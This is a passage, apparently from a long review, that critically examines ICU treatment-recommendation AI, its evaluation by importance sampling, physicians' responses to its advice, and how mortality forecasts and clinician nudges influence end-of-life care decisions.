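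The weakness is that clinicians did not assign past treatments at random. They treat the sickest patients most aggressively, and many of those patients die. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a similar system on 19,275 patients with sepsis and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill. Hardly any such patients had gone untreated, so the records contained many deaths after aggressive treatment and almost none among untreated patients.

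The policy can also depend on arbitrary choices by its designers. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with an algorithm that starts from a random guess. When they repeated the sorting from other random starts, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time.

Komorowski and colleagues tried to reduce the first problem by limiting the AI Clinician to treatments that clinicians had given fairly often. Still, in 237 of the 750 states, 5% or fewer of past decisions matched its recommendation.

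### Scoring a policy without trying it on patients

Trying such a policy on patients without some evidence that it is safe would be reckless, so developers first estimate how patients would have fared under it. They usually use weighted importance sampling. They look for past patients whose clinicians happened to do what the policy recommends, and give extra weight to those whose treatment was unusual, because they stand in for similar patients who were treated differently.

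A patient's weight is a product over all the blocks of the stay:

weight = product of (probability that the policy chooses the treatment given ÷ probability that clinicians choose it)

score = sum of (weight × outcome) ÷ sum of weights

If the policy always recommends a single treatment, the numerator of each fraction is 1 when the clinician gave that treatment and 0 otherwise, so one mismatch makes the whole weight 0.

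Suppose three patients each stayed for two blocks. Anna received the recommended treatment both times. Clinicians choose it for half of patients in her first state and a fifth in her second, so her weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.2), or 10. Ben also received it both times, in states where clinicians choose it half the time, so his weight is 4. Carl received something else in one block, so his weight is 0. If survival counts as 100 and death as −100, the score is (10 × 100 − 4 × 100)/14, or about 43, if Anna lived and Ben died, and about −43 if Anna died and Ben lived.

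With so few usable patients, the score depends heavily on luck, and long stays make this much worse. If clinicians agree with the policy in 70% of blocks, independently from block to block, they will agree throughout a 13-block stay for only about 1% of patients. Gottesman and colleagues tested their policy on 3,855 patients, and on average only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients were also unusual, because they stayed for an average of 3.7 blocks, compared with 13 for patients overall.

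The same difficulty arose in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning to the choice of drugs against blood clots after a stroke. In one analysis of 44,894 patients, the weights were so uneven that the score was about as informative as one from 94 equally weighted patients.

Data from more patients would not remove the bias. Gottesman and colleagues found that, under one version of the method, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored better than both the learned policy and the clinicians. The only patients whose treatment matched this policy were those whose clinicians had seen no need for either treatment, and most of them survived.

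Critics of the AI Clinician made the same point about its score. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the never-treat policy was scored on the healthiest patients, whereas their tool recommended more vasopressor than clinicians had given, so that bias could not explain its score. This is a good answer to the charge that the AI Clinician merely undertreats people, but it doesn't show that patients whose treatment matched the tool's advice were otherwise like those whose treatment didn't. Komorowski and colleagues also accept that scoring a policy from old records is very difficult.

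As a second piece of evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported in the original 2018 paper that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI Clinician's. But Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody. Most recorded doses were small and the large ones went to the sickest patients, so a large gap between the actual and recommended dose often meant only that the patient was very ill. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, also worked on the Gottesman study.

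### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

A hospital still could not predict from a good score what physicians will do with the advice. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave a version of the AI Clinician to 24 intensive care clinicians at an American academic hospital system and asked them to think aloud. Each clinician decided how to treat four real patients from past records, the first without the tool and the other three with it. The researchers had picked moments when the tool's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done.

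The clinicians chose the tool's full recommendation about 42% of the time, compared with 33% when they could not see it. From these figures alone, it would seem that the advice did very little. But what the clinicians said while deciding revealed four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own assessment in every decision |
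| Negotiate | 12 | Took up some parts of a recommendation and rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted a recommendation whole or dismissed it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

Negotiating with the tool means adapting its advice. One physician agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours. Another accepted the general plan and was glad to let the tool set the amount of fluid. Even the physicians who negotiated made half of their decisions without apparent influence from the tool.

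Some of the resistance was to the tool's small doses of fluid. Its third level was 75 ml over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". It was this low because the tool's designers had set the levels by dividing past doses into groups of similar size, and most of those doses were small. Clinicians also wanted to examine the patient, for example by raising her legs to see whether extra blood returning to the heart helped, and several thought such a test would be more informative than anything in the tool's data.

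The four groups are based on only three decisions per clinician, so a clinician who "ignored" the tool here might well "negotiate" with it in other decisions. The study is therefore better evidence that clinicians sometimes accept advice in part than of how often they do. A trial that records only "followed" or "not followed" would miss this partial acceptance, and with it much of a treatment recommender's influence.

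### Safe and unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

If physicians mostly trim and delay advice, they might also catch the dangerous parts. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, with 38 physicians in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Each physician saw six simulated patients, represented by a mannequin with a working monitor and a paper chart. A researcher acted as the nurse. The physician prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour, saw the AI's advice and then prescribed again.

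The researchers wrote all the advice themselves. Each physician received six recommendations, four safe and two unsafe (extreme overdoses or underdoses). One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. Physicians also said whether they would stop the advised dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

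The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives the first figure as 92%, but that includes cases where the physician asked for a senior opinion. The 29% excludes such cases, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare it with. Physicians had also asked for a senior opinion in 40% of trials before they saw any advice, so a request did not always mean they had noticed the danger.

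That is encouraging, but the errors were meant to be ones most intensivists would recognise, and physicians would still have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses go ahead. The 29% is harder to judge, because a physician may have had good reasons to stop a dose that the researchers considered safe but not necessarily best.

Physicians changed at least one dose in 46% of trials. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. But unsafe advice was also much further from what physicians had planned, and the weight of advice, which measures the shift relative to that distance, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A physician could therefore refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still be influenced by that dose when prescribing. Physicians who were most influenced by unsafe advice tended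 to ask for senior help, which might have corrected the error on a real ward.

For half of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse then tried up to three times to persuade the physician not to stop the dose. Two physicians, both junior, agreed to let an unsafe dose run. The other 36 did not change their decision.

Eye-tracking glasses also recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. Nagendran and colleagues report that these physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, such as the measurements that had most influenced the advice. Physicians fixated on each kind an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was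 too small to rule out a real difference.

Physicians also did not look more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with what they already thought, without investigating how the tool had arrived at it. This works for a tenfold overdose but would work less well for a dose that looked normal and was wrong for a reason that was easy to miss in the chart. Physicians' reports of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

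### A tool that does worse in complex cases

Sivaraman and colleagues (2026) scored their tool on past records and also tested it in an experiment with physicians. The tool is simpler than the AI Clinician. It finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, groups them by which of 12 treatments they received, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Suppose 40 of the 100 received one treatment and 6 died (15%), while 10 received another and 1 died (10%). The tool would recommend the second treatment, although one more death would have raised its rate to 20%.

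The researchers scored the tool on 6,928 patients it had not been trained on, using weighted importance sampling. Survival counted as +15 and death as −15, with small adjustments as the patient's organs improved or deteriorated. To reduce the method's worst problems, they gave patients with mismatches a small weight instead of none and capped the largest weights. The table shows how much higher the tool scored than the clinicians who had treated the patients.

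| Patients | Number | Tool's score minus clinicians' (95% confidence interval) | Significantly worse than in other cases? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 6,928 | 2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) | |
| Plausible treatments very different from each other | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | Yes |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | Yes |
| Many plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | No |
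| Severe organ failure | 1,819 | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | No |

The tool lost its advantage in some kinds of complex cases, where physicians would most want help. But all four intervals for complex cases include zero, so the data do not establish that the tool was worse than clinicians for those patients. It did about as well for patients with severe organ failure as for everyone else, which suggests that the difficulty came from conflicting signs rather than from how ill the patients were.

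The overall advantage is also somewhat suspect. Preventing a death is worth 30 points on this scale, so a gain of 2.97 would correspond to roughly ten fewer deaths per 100 patients if survival accounted for all of it. That would be a surprisingly large benefit from adjusting fluid and vasopressors, and part of the gain probably comes from the scoring method. Sivaraman and colleagues took their points system from *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), which does not score its own policy this way because an obviously bad policy can score very well.

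### One recommendation, several options or a warning

Sivaraman and colleagues recruited 228 American critical care physicians for the experiment between October and December 2025 and gave each four to six complex vignettes based on real patients. One described a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53, who had already received a litre of fluid and had faint crackles in her lungs. More fluid might raise her blood pressure or make it harder for her to breathe.

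Each physician saw advice in one of three formats: the single treatment with the lowest predicted mortality, two or three treatments to consider, or one to three treatments to avoid. The researchers expected the less prescriptive formats to leave more room for physicians' own reasoning and so protect them from bad advice. Each physician also decided one randomly chosen case without advice.

Five experienced intensivists had rated every possible treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the tool's output. A choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

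| Format | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always obeyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did 24.5 percentage points better than they would have by following it. Physicians without advice also did much better than the tool, so this gap does not measure the tool's benefit. The possible benefit is the 9.2-point difference between physicians with advice (56.3%) and those without it (47.1%), which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The preregistered analysis, which used the full range of ratings, also found no significant improvement over unaided decisions.

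A single recommendation produced significantly better choices than a list of options to avoid, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Physicians disliked the list, and 23 of them said they would rather know what to do than what not to do. Several who saw options to consider were frustrated to find opposing treatments together. A single recommendation may have let physicians give more attention to the patient, but the experiment did not measure attention.

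### How physicians improved on weak advice

Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the result to adaptation. They arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and called a treatment adjacent if it matched the recommendation on one axis and was one step away on the other. For example, if the tool advised fluid and no vasopressor, the same fluid with one vasopressor would be adjacent.

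When a single recommendation was good, physicians who saw it chose an adjacent treatment 21.3% of the time, compared with 48.7% for those who had not seen it. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose an adjacent treatment 38.8% of the time with the advice and 25.5% without it. Physicians apparently adopted good recommendations but moved only partway toward poor ones. For the woman with the kidney infection, one of the plans that became more popular was to start a vasopressor only if fluid failed, which the tool could not have recommended because its 12 treatments included no conditional plans.

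The share of physicians who took the tool's exact recommendation rose by a similar amount whether the recommendation was good or poor, so some physicians accepted treatments they should have overridden.

The account of adaptation is plausible but rests on an analysis of only six patients, which the researchers added after collecting the data. When the advice was poor, treatments adjacent to the recommended one were much more likely to be optimal than those further away. If the best treatment for these patients was one step from the tool's recommendation, any pull towards the tool would have improved decisions, even if the physicians had not noticed that the advice was flawed. With other patients, the same pull could lead physicians away from the best treatment.

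The proposed reason for adaptation is that disagreement made physicians think again. Seven participants wrote that the advice made them think harder or re-evaluate the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. Physicians shown a single recommendation were also more likely to report second-guessing their plan.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of how physicians reason. They observed six intensive care teams on morning rounds, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud about four complex patients. The physicians saw eight kinds of information in various combinations, including unusual features of the case, predicted risks, what other clinicians had done and a recommended plan.

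Merely mentioning a treatment could prompt physicians to consider it. In the case of a man with worsening breathing and a positive fluid balance, 12 of the 19 physicians whose screen mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) considered giving them, and nine did. Only one of the six physicians without the tool considered them.

Other cues helped physicians reach conclusions that the tool did not favour. One screen flagged a woman's history of heart valve disease, which might be a reason to limit fluid. Four of the five physicians who saw it looked more closely, decided that the disease had resolved and felt able to give more fluid. In another case, the tool favoured giving neither fluid nor vasopressors to a woman with cirrhosis and failing kidneys. A physician who disagreed looked for a reason she needed a vasopressor and arrived at a possible diagnosis of hepatorenal syndrome, in which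 liver disease causes the kidneys to fail.

Physicians rarely accepted information that contradicted their first assessment unless it led them to a new explanation of the case. Some were reassured to learn that no treatment had a clear advantage, and felt free to choose the one they knew best. A count of accepted recommendations would record both responses as failures of the tool, although it had prompted useful thought. The study did not measure whether the resulting decisions were better.

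### Better advice can look wrong

The ratings in the 2026 experiment are the most reasonable standard available, but they measure agreement with experts rather than patient survival. The five intensivists gave ratings that differed by more than three points on the seven-point scale for 28 of the 88 treatments, and had to discuss those cases to reach a consensus. If the tool had found a treatment that saves more lives than anything in current practice, the panel might well have rated it poorly, and physicians who rejected it would have scored well.

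Festor and colleagues call a version of this problem the "mysterious oracle dilemma". To improve on physicians' decisions, a tool must sometimes recommend something they would not do, and this may look just like a mistake to the person checking it.

Suppose a tool disagrees with a physician about 30 patients, and its advice would be better than her plan for 20 of them and worse for 10. All 30 recommendations look equally odd to her, and she overrides 80% of each group, avoiding 8 harmful treatments but losing 16 beneficial ones. Her patients would gain a great deal if she overrode only the harmful advice, but she cannot identify it by her sense of what is normal. That sense does help when harmful advice is more extreme than beneficial advice, as it was in the Imperial College simulation.

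In the 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, the tool recommended a vasopressor for a patient who had not yet received much fluid, and one clinician objected, "We never jump straight to vasopressors." Clinicians had learned this approach from the guidelines, but some evidence suggested that earlier vasopressors could help, and expert opinion was moving in that direction. Nobody could tell whether the tool had found a better treatment for this patient or had learned a false pattern from the records.

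Another clinician in that study proposed measuring how often the tool agreed with the clinician's own decisions, and letting it run by itself if agreement reached 95%. This would be a sensible test for a tool meant to save work, but a tool that passed it could improve at most 5% of the clinician's decisions.

A randomised trial could test strange-looking advice by measuring survival, but it cannot show the value of advice that most physicians override. This is a problem because several clinicians in the 2023 study said they would want to see good trial results before trusting the tool.

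Gottesman and colleagues recommend keeping a treatment policy learned from patient records close to what physicians already do. More past patients will then have been treated as the policy recommends, which makes estimates of how well it works more reliable. Physicians also have less reason to reject it. They think such a tool could help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". This approach won't discover treatments that nobody has tried, but past records couldn't provide good evidence for those treatments anyway.

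Sivaraman and colleagues suggested in 2023 that researchers could validate individual recommendations for particular kinds of patient before introducing them. For example, if a tool keeps recommending early vasopressors for one group, a trial could randomly assign those patients to early vasopressors or to fluid first. The trial protocol would determine the treatment, so the result would not depend on whether physicians trusted the tool.

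## Forecasts of death and the withdrawal of treatment

A mortality forecast gives only the probability that a patient will die within some period, such as the hospital stay or the next six months. But it can influence an irreversible decision, because physicians often stop a ventilator when they expect the patient to die anyway. According to Ghoshal, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *How prognostic information influences care planning in adult intensive care units*, decisions to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment often precede 50% to 90% of deaths in intensive care. By contrast, a physician who takes a dosing tool's advice can watch the patient's blood pressure and change the dose an hour later.

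### A group's risk and one patient's prospects

Intensive care units have calculated mortality forecasts since the 1980s. APACHE II, one of the best-known scores, estimates the risk of death from a patient's measurements, age and chronic illnesses. Ghoshal and colleagues note that hospitals mainly use such scores to assess the quality of their care, and for that purpose a score only has to be right on average.

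If a score is right on average, about 90 of every 100 patients given a 90% risk of death will die. A physician cannot tell from the forecast which ten will live, and 90% may not be the best estimate for any of the patients. Suppose the score does not measure frailty, and 50 of the 100 patients are frail and have a 98% risk, while the other 50 are not frail and have an 82% risk. The 90% forecast is then too low for the frail patients and too high for the others. A physician who knows that her patient was walking two miles a day last week has a good reason to lower the figure.

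A forecast of death also leaves out what survival would be like and whether the patient would want it. *Medical futility and its challenges*, a review of research on treatment that may no longer help, makes this point about severity scores. It adds that critically ill patients are more likely than healthy people, such as their physicians and nurses, to choose intensive treatment with little chance of success. Some developers have instead tried to predict patients' preferences or model intensivists' choices.

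### The SUPPORT trial

SUPPORT, an early and very large trial in five American teaching hospitals, tested whether giving physicians forecasts would improve the care of dying patients (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995, *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*).

The researchers first observed 4,301 patients with life-threatening illnesses for two years and found serious problems. When patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), only 47% of their physicians knew. Physicians wrote 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death. Relatives reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital were in moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

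The controlled phase included another 4,804 patients. The researchers randomly assigned groups of physicians, by specialty, to the intervention or to usual care. Physicians in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chance of surviving to each day of the next six months, the likely outcome of CPR, and disability after two months. A specially trained nurse also met repeatedly with the patient, family and staff to find out what the patient wanted, explain the prognosis and encourage planning.

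None of the five outcomes the researchers had hoped to change improved significantly. A ratio of 1 in the table means no difference between the groups.

| Outcome | Adjusted ratio, intervention to control (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- |
| Do-not-resuscitate orders: how many and how early | 1.02 (0.90 to 1.15) |
| Physicians' knowledge that a patient did not want CPR | 1.22 (0.99 to 1.49) |
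| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) |
| Reported pain | 1.15 (1.00 to 1.33) |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 (0.99 to 1.12) |

Physicians may have learned a little more about their patients' wishes, since that interval only just includes 1. But they did not write orders noticeably earlier or keep dying patients in intensive care for much less time, and reported pain was, if anything, worse. Only slightly more patients discussed their CPR preferences in the intervention group (40%) than in the control group (37%).

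### Rival explanations for the failure

Critics offered many explanations in the following years, which Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000) sorted into eleven categories in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*. Some critics thought the message never properly reached the physicians, because the hospitals had not carried out the intervention as designed, the reports presented the information badly, the nurses were easy to ignore or the approach was too polite. Others thought it came too late in each patient's illness, or that it should have focused on primary care physicians. Another group blamed the trial for its choice of patients and outcomes, or for treating do-not-resuscitate decisions as a simple yes or no. Some argued that usual care had no serious flaws to correct, which is hard to reconcile with what the first phase found about pain.

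Lynn and colleagues examined ten of these explanations and concluded that none adequately explained the failure. Several of these researchers had worked on SUPPORT, so they were partly judging criticisms of their own trial. They also rejected each explanation separately, so several small faults together could still account for the failure. They left to a companion paper the eleventh explanation, that SUPPORT was wrong to try to improve patients' experience by improving individual decisions. If physicians mostly follow their hospital's routine, better information about one patient may change little unless the routine changes too.

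A more recent experiment tested a forecast without a nurse or other help. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 American oncologists about three fictional patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated how long each patient would live and said whether they would discuss future care with the patient and refer them to palliative care. They then saw a forecast from an invented algorithm and answered again. The share of accurate estimates rose from 54.9% to 75.8%, but only 1.3% of the recommendations about discussing future care and 0.7% of those about palliative care changed.

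The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers scored answers against the same estimates they used to build the forecasts. An oncologist who copied the number therefore counted as accurate. Telling oncologists only how a patient compared with their other patients had no effect. The finding about decisions is also weak, because there was little room for improvement. For the patient with the worst prognosis, 98.0% of oncologists had already recommended planning and 94.1% palliative care. Fewer had recommended these for the patient with the best prognosis, but a reassuring forecast gave the rest no reason to recommend them.

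A trial in three Australian hospitals found something similar with real patients. In *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments* (White, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), trained staff screened patients aged 75 or over for signs that they were near the end of life. Clinical teams then saw a flag beside the patient's name or in the notes, and could also choose to receive emails. Among 4,268 flagged patients, the probability of going to intensive care was one percentage point lower when teams received the flags, a difference that could easily be due to chance, though readmissions fell by eight percentage points. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the hospitals during the trial, and the flags did not recommend any particular action.

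### The Penn trial

In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) at the University of Pennsylvania gave oncology clinicians a specific task to go with the forecast. They wanted clinicians to hold more serious illness conversations, which are structured discussions of what patients understand about their illness and what matters most to them. Oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to twelve months.

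The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine cancer clinics. All the clinics began with usual care, and the researchers randomly determined when each would start the intervention, which had three parts:

- a weekly email told clinicians how many serious illness conversations they had held in the past four weeks and compared them with their colleagues
- the email linked to a list of up to six patients with appointments in the coming week, chosen by an algorithm as having the highest risk of dying within 180 days
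- on the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider a conversation, unless she had opted out

The list included only patients with a predicted risk of at least 10% and described them as patients "who may benefit from" a conversation. Clinicians therefore received names and a suggestion, whereas SUPPORT physicians had received survival estimates.

Clinicians recorded conversations in 3.6% of encounters with high-risk patients before the intervention and 15.2% after it began, which still left about 85% without a recorded conversation. For all patients, the rate rose from 1.3% to 4.6%. The researchers counted notes that used a particular template, so they would have missed conversations that clinicians did not record there.

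The increase lasted. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the clinics for 40 weeks and found conversation rates of 3.4% in the control period and 13.5% in the intervention period. Among patients who died, those in the intervention period were less likely than those in the control period to receive chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days (7.5% compared with 10.4%). They were about as likely to die in hospital, enter intensive care in their last month or enrol in a hospice.

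The result for cancer drugs is fragile. The raw percentages give a 30% reduction in the odds of late treatment, but the reduction after statistical adjustment was 75%. The control figure comes from only 24 treated patients. Among patients the algorithm had flagged, the rate fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, which was not statistically significant.

The Penn trial therefore did better than SUPPORT mainly at getting physicians to talk to patients. What happened to dying patients afterwards differed less between the two trials than the fourfold increase in conversations would suggest.

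### Separating the forecast from the nudges

Each Penn clinic received the feedback, the list and the reminders together, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered. The table gives three invented sets of results that each fit the change from roughly 4% to 15%. "Nudges" here means feedback and reminders that do not depend on a forecast, such as a reminder for every patient with advanced cancer.

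| Possible explanation | Usual care | Forecast alone | Nudges alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The nudges do nearly all the work | 4% | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| The forecast does nearly all the work | 4% | 14% | 5% | 15% |
| Each needs the other | 4% | 5% | 5% | 15% |

The Penn researchers observed only the first and last columns. Manz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effects, but suspect that the opt-out reminder mattered most.

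Comparison with colleagues probably contributed little, because clinicians had already been receiving a version of it in weekly emails for about a year before the trial and throughout the control period. Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues tested peer comparison directly in a second Penn trial, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (2024). They kept the reminders about high-risk patients for all clinicians, and randomly assigned some clinicians to receive weekly peer comparisons and some patients to receive a short questionnaire. Within six months, 11.2% of patients with neither addition had a recorded conversation, compared with 11.5% with either one alone and 14.1% with both. The benefit of the combination was barely statistically significant, and neither addition, alone or combined, changed referrals to palliative care or how aggressively physicians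 treated dying patients.

Conversations also increased with patients the algorithm had not flagged, from 0.9% to 3.0% of encounters in the 40-week data. The Penn researchers suggest that clinicians had become used to thinking about mortality. The absolute increase was much larger for flagged patients, so the list probably did direct clinicians' attention, but at least part of the effect did not depend on a patient being flagged.

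Two trials published in 2025 suggest that what physicians are asked to do matters a good deal. One of them, *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, compared two prompts in intensive care. According to the PAIR Center, the research group that ran the trial in 17 units, one prompt asked clinicians to record the patient's expected condition in six months. The other asked whether they had offered care focused on comfort and, if not, why not. CAPC's *Clinical trial evaluates electronic nudges to improve ICU clinicians serious illness communication* reports that neither prompt shortened hospital stays. But with the comfort care prompt, 10.9% of patients went to a hospice, compared with 7.3% without it, and orders for comfort care came about a day earlier, with no significant change in mortality. Clinicians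 made their own prognoses in this trial, so the result is more relevant to thinking about prognosis than to receiving a forecast from software.

The other trial, *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), made palliative care consultations the default. An algorithm identified 562 patients with advanced cancer at a network of community clinics. For some of them, the system ordered a consultation automatically, and a clinician who did not want it had to opt out and give a reason. Of these patients, 44% had a consultation, compared with 8% of those receiving usual care. Treatment with cancer drugs near the end of life was also less common (6% compared with 16%). The algorithm had selected the patients in both groups, so selection alone cannot explain the difference.

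PulmCCM's *Atrium Health and UPenn test pressuring doctors to offer more comfort care*, an article in a critical care newsletter, objects that such programmes threaten physicians' autonomy and that hospitals may have motives other than the patient's good. A physician still makes the decision, since she can decline a default order, but having to justify each refusal puts some pressure on her. A hospital may also save money when patients choose less treatment. The objection is stronger when the default limits treatment than when it only arranges a conversation or a consultation.

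Across the wider literature, prompts increase recorded conversations, though by less than Penn's figures might suggest. Poco, Shah and Malhotra (2026), in *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, reviewed 51 studies and estimated that prompts multiplied the odds of a recorded discussion by 3.3. In randomised trials the figure was 2.2, which would raise a rate of 4% to about 8%. Prompts combined with other measures, such as training, had larger effects than prompts alone. Poco, Shah and Malhotra rated none of the 16 randomised trials as having a low risk of bias. Only 5 of the 19 studies that measured palliative care referrals found a significant increase.

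### A prompt to talk and advice to withdraw

The Penn list would have been a poor guide to withdrawing treatment. Only 795 of the 2,261 patients it flagged (35.2%) had died by the end of follow-up. The algorithm also failed to flag 622 of the 1,417 patients who died.

These errors are tolerable when the algorithm only prompts a clinician to talk with a patient. A patient who has the conversation and then lives for years has lost little and may have gained something, and a clinician can still talk to a patient whom the algorithm missed. In the threshold *H*/(*B* + *H*) from the discussion of sepsis alerts, the harm *H* of an unnecessary conversation is small compared with the benefit *B* of a timely one, so prompting at a risk of only 10% makes sense.

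In decisions to withdraw treatment, *H* is the loss of a life that treatment would have saved, and *B* is sparing a dying patient some days of burdensome treatment. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 99%. But the ratio depends on the patient. Someone who regards survival with severe brain damage as worse than death would set a much lower threshold than someone who wants every chance of life, and the designers of a score cannot know which view a given patient holds.

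A conversation can supply that information and may lead to either more or less treatment. In the trial by Takvorian and colleagues, 88.3% of the patients who answered the questionnaire wanted to know "all the details", and 62.1% were willing to go through "everything" for the chance of a longer life.

It is also unclear how much a forecast would sway a family. In *Ethical Considerations Involving Timing of Decision to Withdraw Life-Sustaining Therapy* (Kusterbeck, 2025), May Hua, an anaesthesiologist at Columbia University, says that intensive care scores routinely put a patient's risk of death at 80% to 90% without changing whether the family wants to stop treatment. But a score could influence the physician who explains the prognosis, and the family might never hear of the score.

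The two kinds of advice also differ in whether anyone can discover a mistake. If an algorithm flags a patient for a conversation and he lives another ten years, his survival shows that he was not about to die. If physicians withdraw treatment because of a mistaken forecast, the patient dies and the forecast appears to have been right.

### The self-fulfilling prophecy

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, a paper on the ethics of predicting recovery from coma, gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old who remains unconscious after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, and his physicians and family agree to withdraw treatment. This may be a reasonable decision, according to the paper. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will ever find out, because acting on it led to Hans's death.

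Over many patients, the same process can make an inaccurate score look accurate. Suppose a score predicts a 90% risk of death for each of 100 patients, but 30 of them would survive with full treatment, so the true risk is 70%. Physicians withdraw treatment from 80 of them, regardless of their true prognosis.

| | Full treatment continued | Treatment withdrawn | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 20 | 80 | 100 |
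| Would survive with full treatment | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Actually survive | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Observed mortality is 94%, so a hospital that checks the score against its records will conclude that the 90% prediction was about right or slightly too low. The 24 patients who died but would have lived if treatment had continued do not show up as errors. If developers retrain the score on these records, it will predict a higher risk for future patients.

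In this example, looking only at the 20 patients who continued treatment, 14 of whom died (70%), would reveal the problem because withdrawal was unrelated to true prognosis. In practice, physicians tend to withdraw treatment from the patients they think are sickest, so those who continue are likely to be healthier and their survival rate too favourable for the group as a whole. Without some assumption about how the other 80 would have fared, the records are compatible with anything from 6 to 86 of the original 100 surviving with full treatment.

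Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so he doesn't get it and dies, as do others like him. When developers update the model, it predicts a 0% chance for such patients. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital has no recent cases to learn this from.

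A forecast can also prove false because physicians acted on it. If a model warns that a patient's blood pressure will fall and physicians prevent it, the warning looks like a false alarm. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a model whose warnings lead to very effective treatment may therefore look worse after a hospital adopts it. For forecasts of death, both effects could occur at once, with some patients dying because physicians gave up and others living because physicians tried harder. The two effects could even cancel out, leaving overall mortality close to the prediction.

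The mortality that a score is trained on depends on how often hospitals withdraw treatment. If physicians in the example had withdrawn treatment from 20 patients instead of 80, again regardless of prognosis, 24 of the remaining 80 would have survived and mortality would have been 76% instead of 94%. Hospitals differ in how often they withdraw treatment. Kusterbeck describes a study of 155,639 patients with severe traumatic brain injury in which researchers trained models to predict withdrawal. The hospital's overall rate of withdrawal was among the three most important predictors, along with the patient's age and level of consciousness. Ayham Alkhachroum, one of the researchers, said the models predict "what is likely to happen, not what ought to happen," and so warned against using them to make decisions for individual patients.

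### Haemorrhage scores and early withdrawal

The ICH score is a scale from 0 to 6 for intracerebral haemorrhage, or bleeding within the brain. Patients get points for reduced consciousness, a large volume of blood, blood in the brain's fluid-filled cavities, bleeding in the lower back part of the brain, and being 80 or older. Its developers intended it to help clinicians describe how severe a haemorrhage was and cautioned against using it to predict a patient's outcome.

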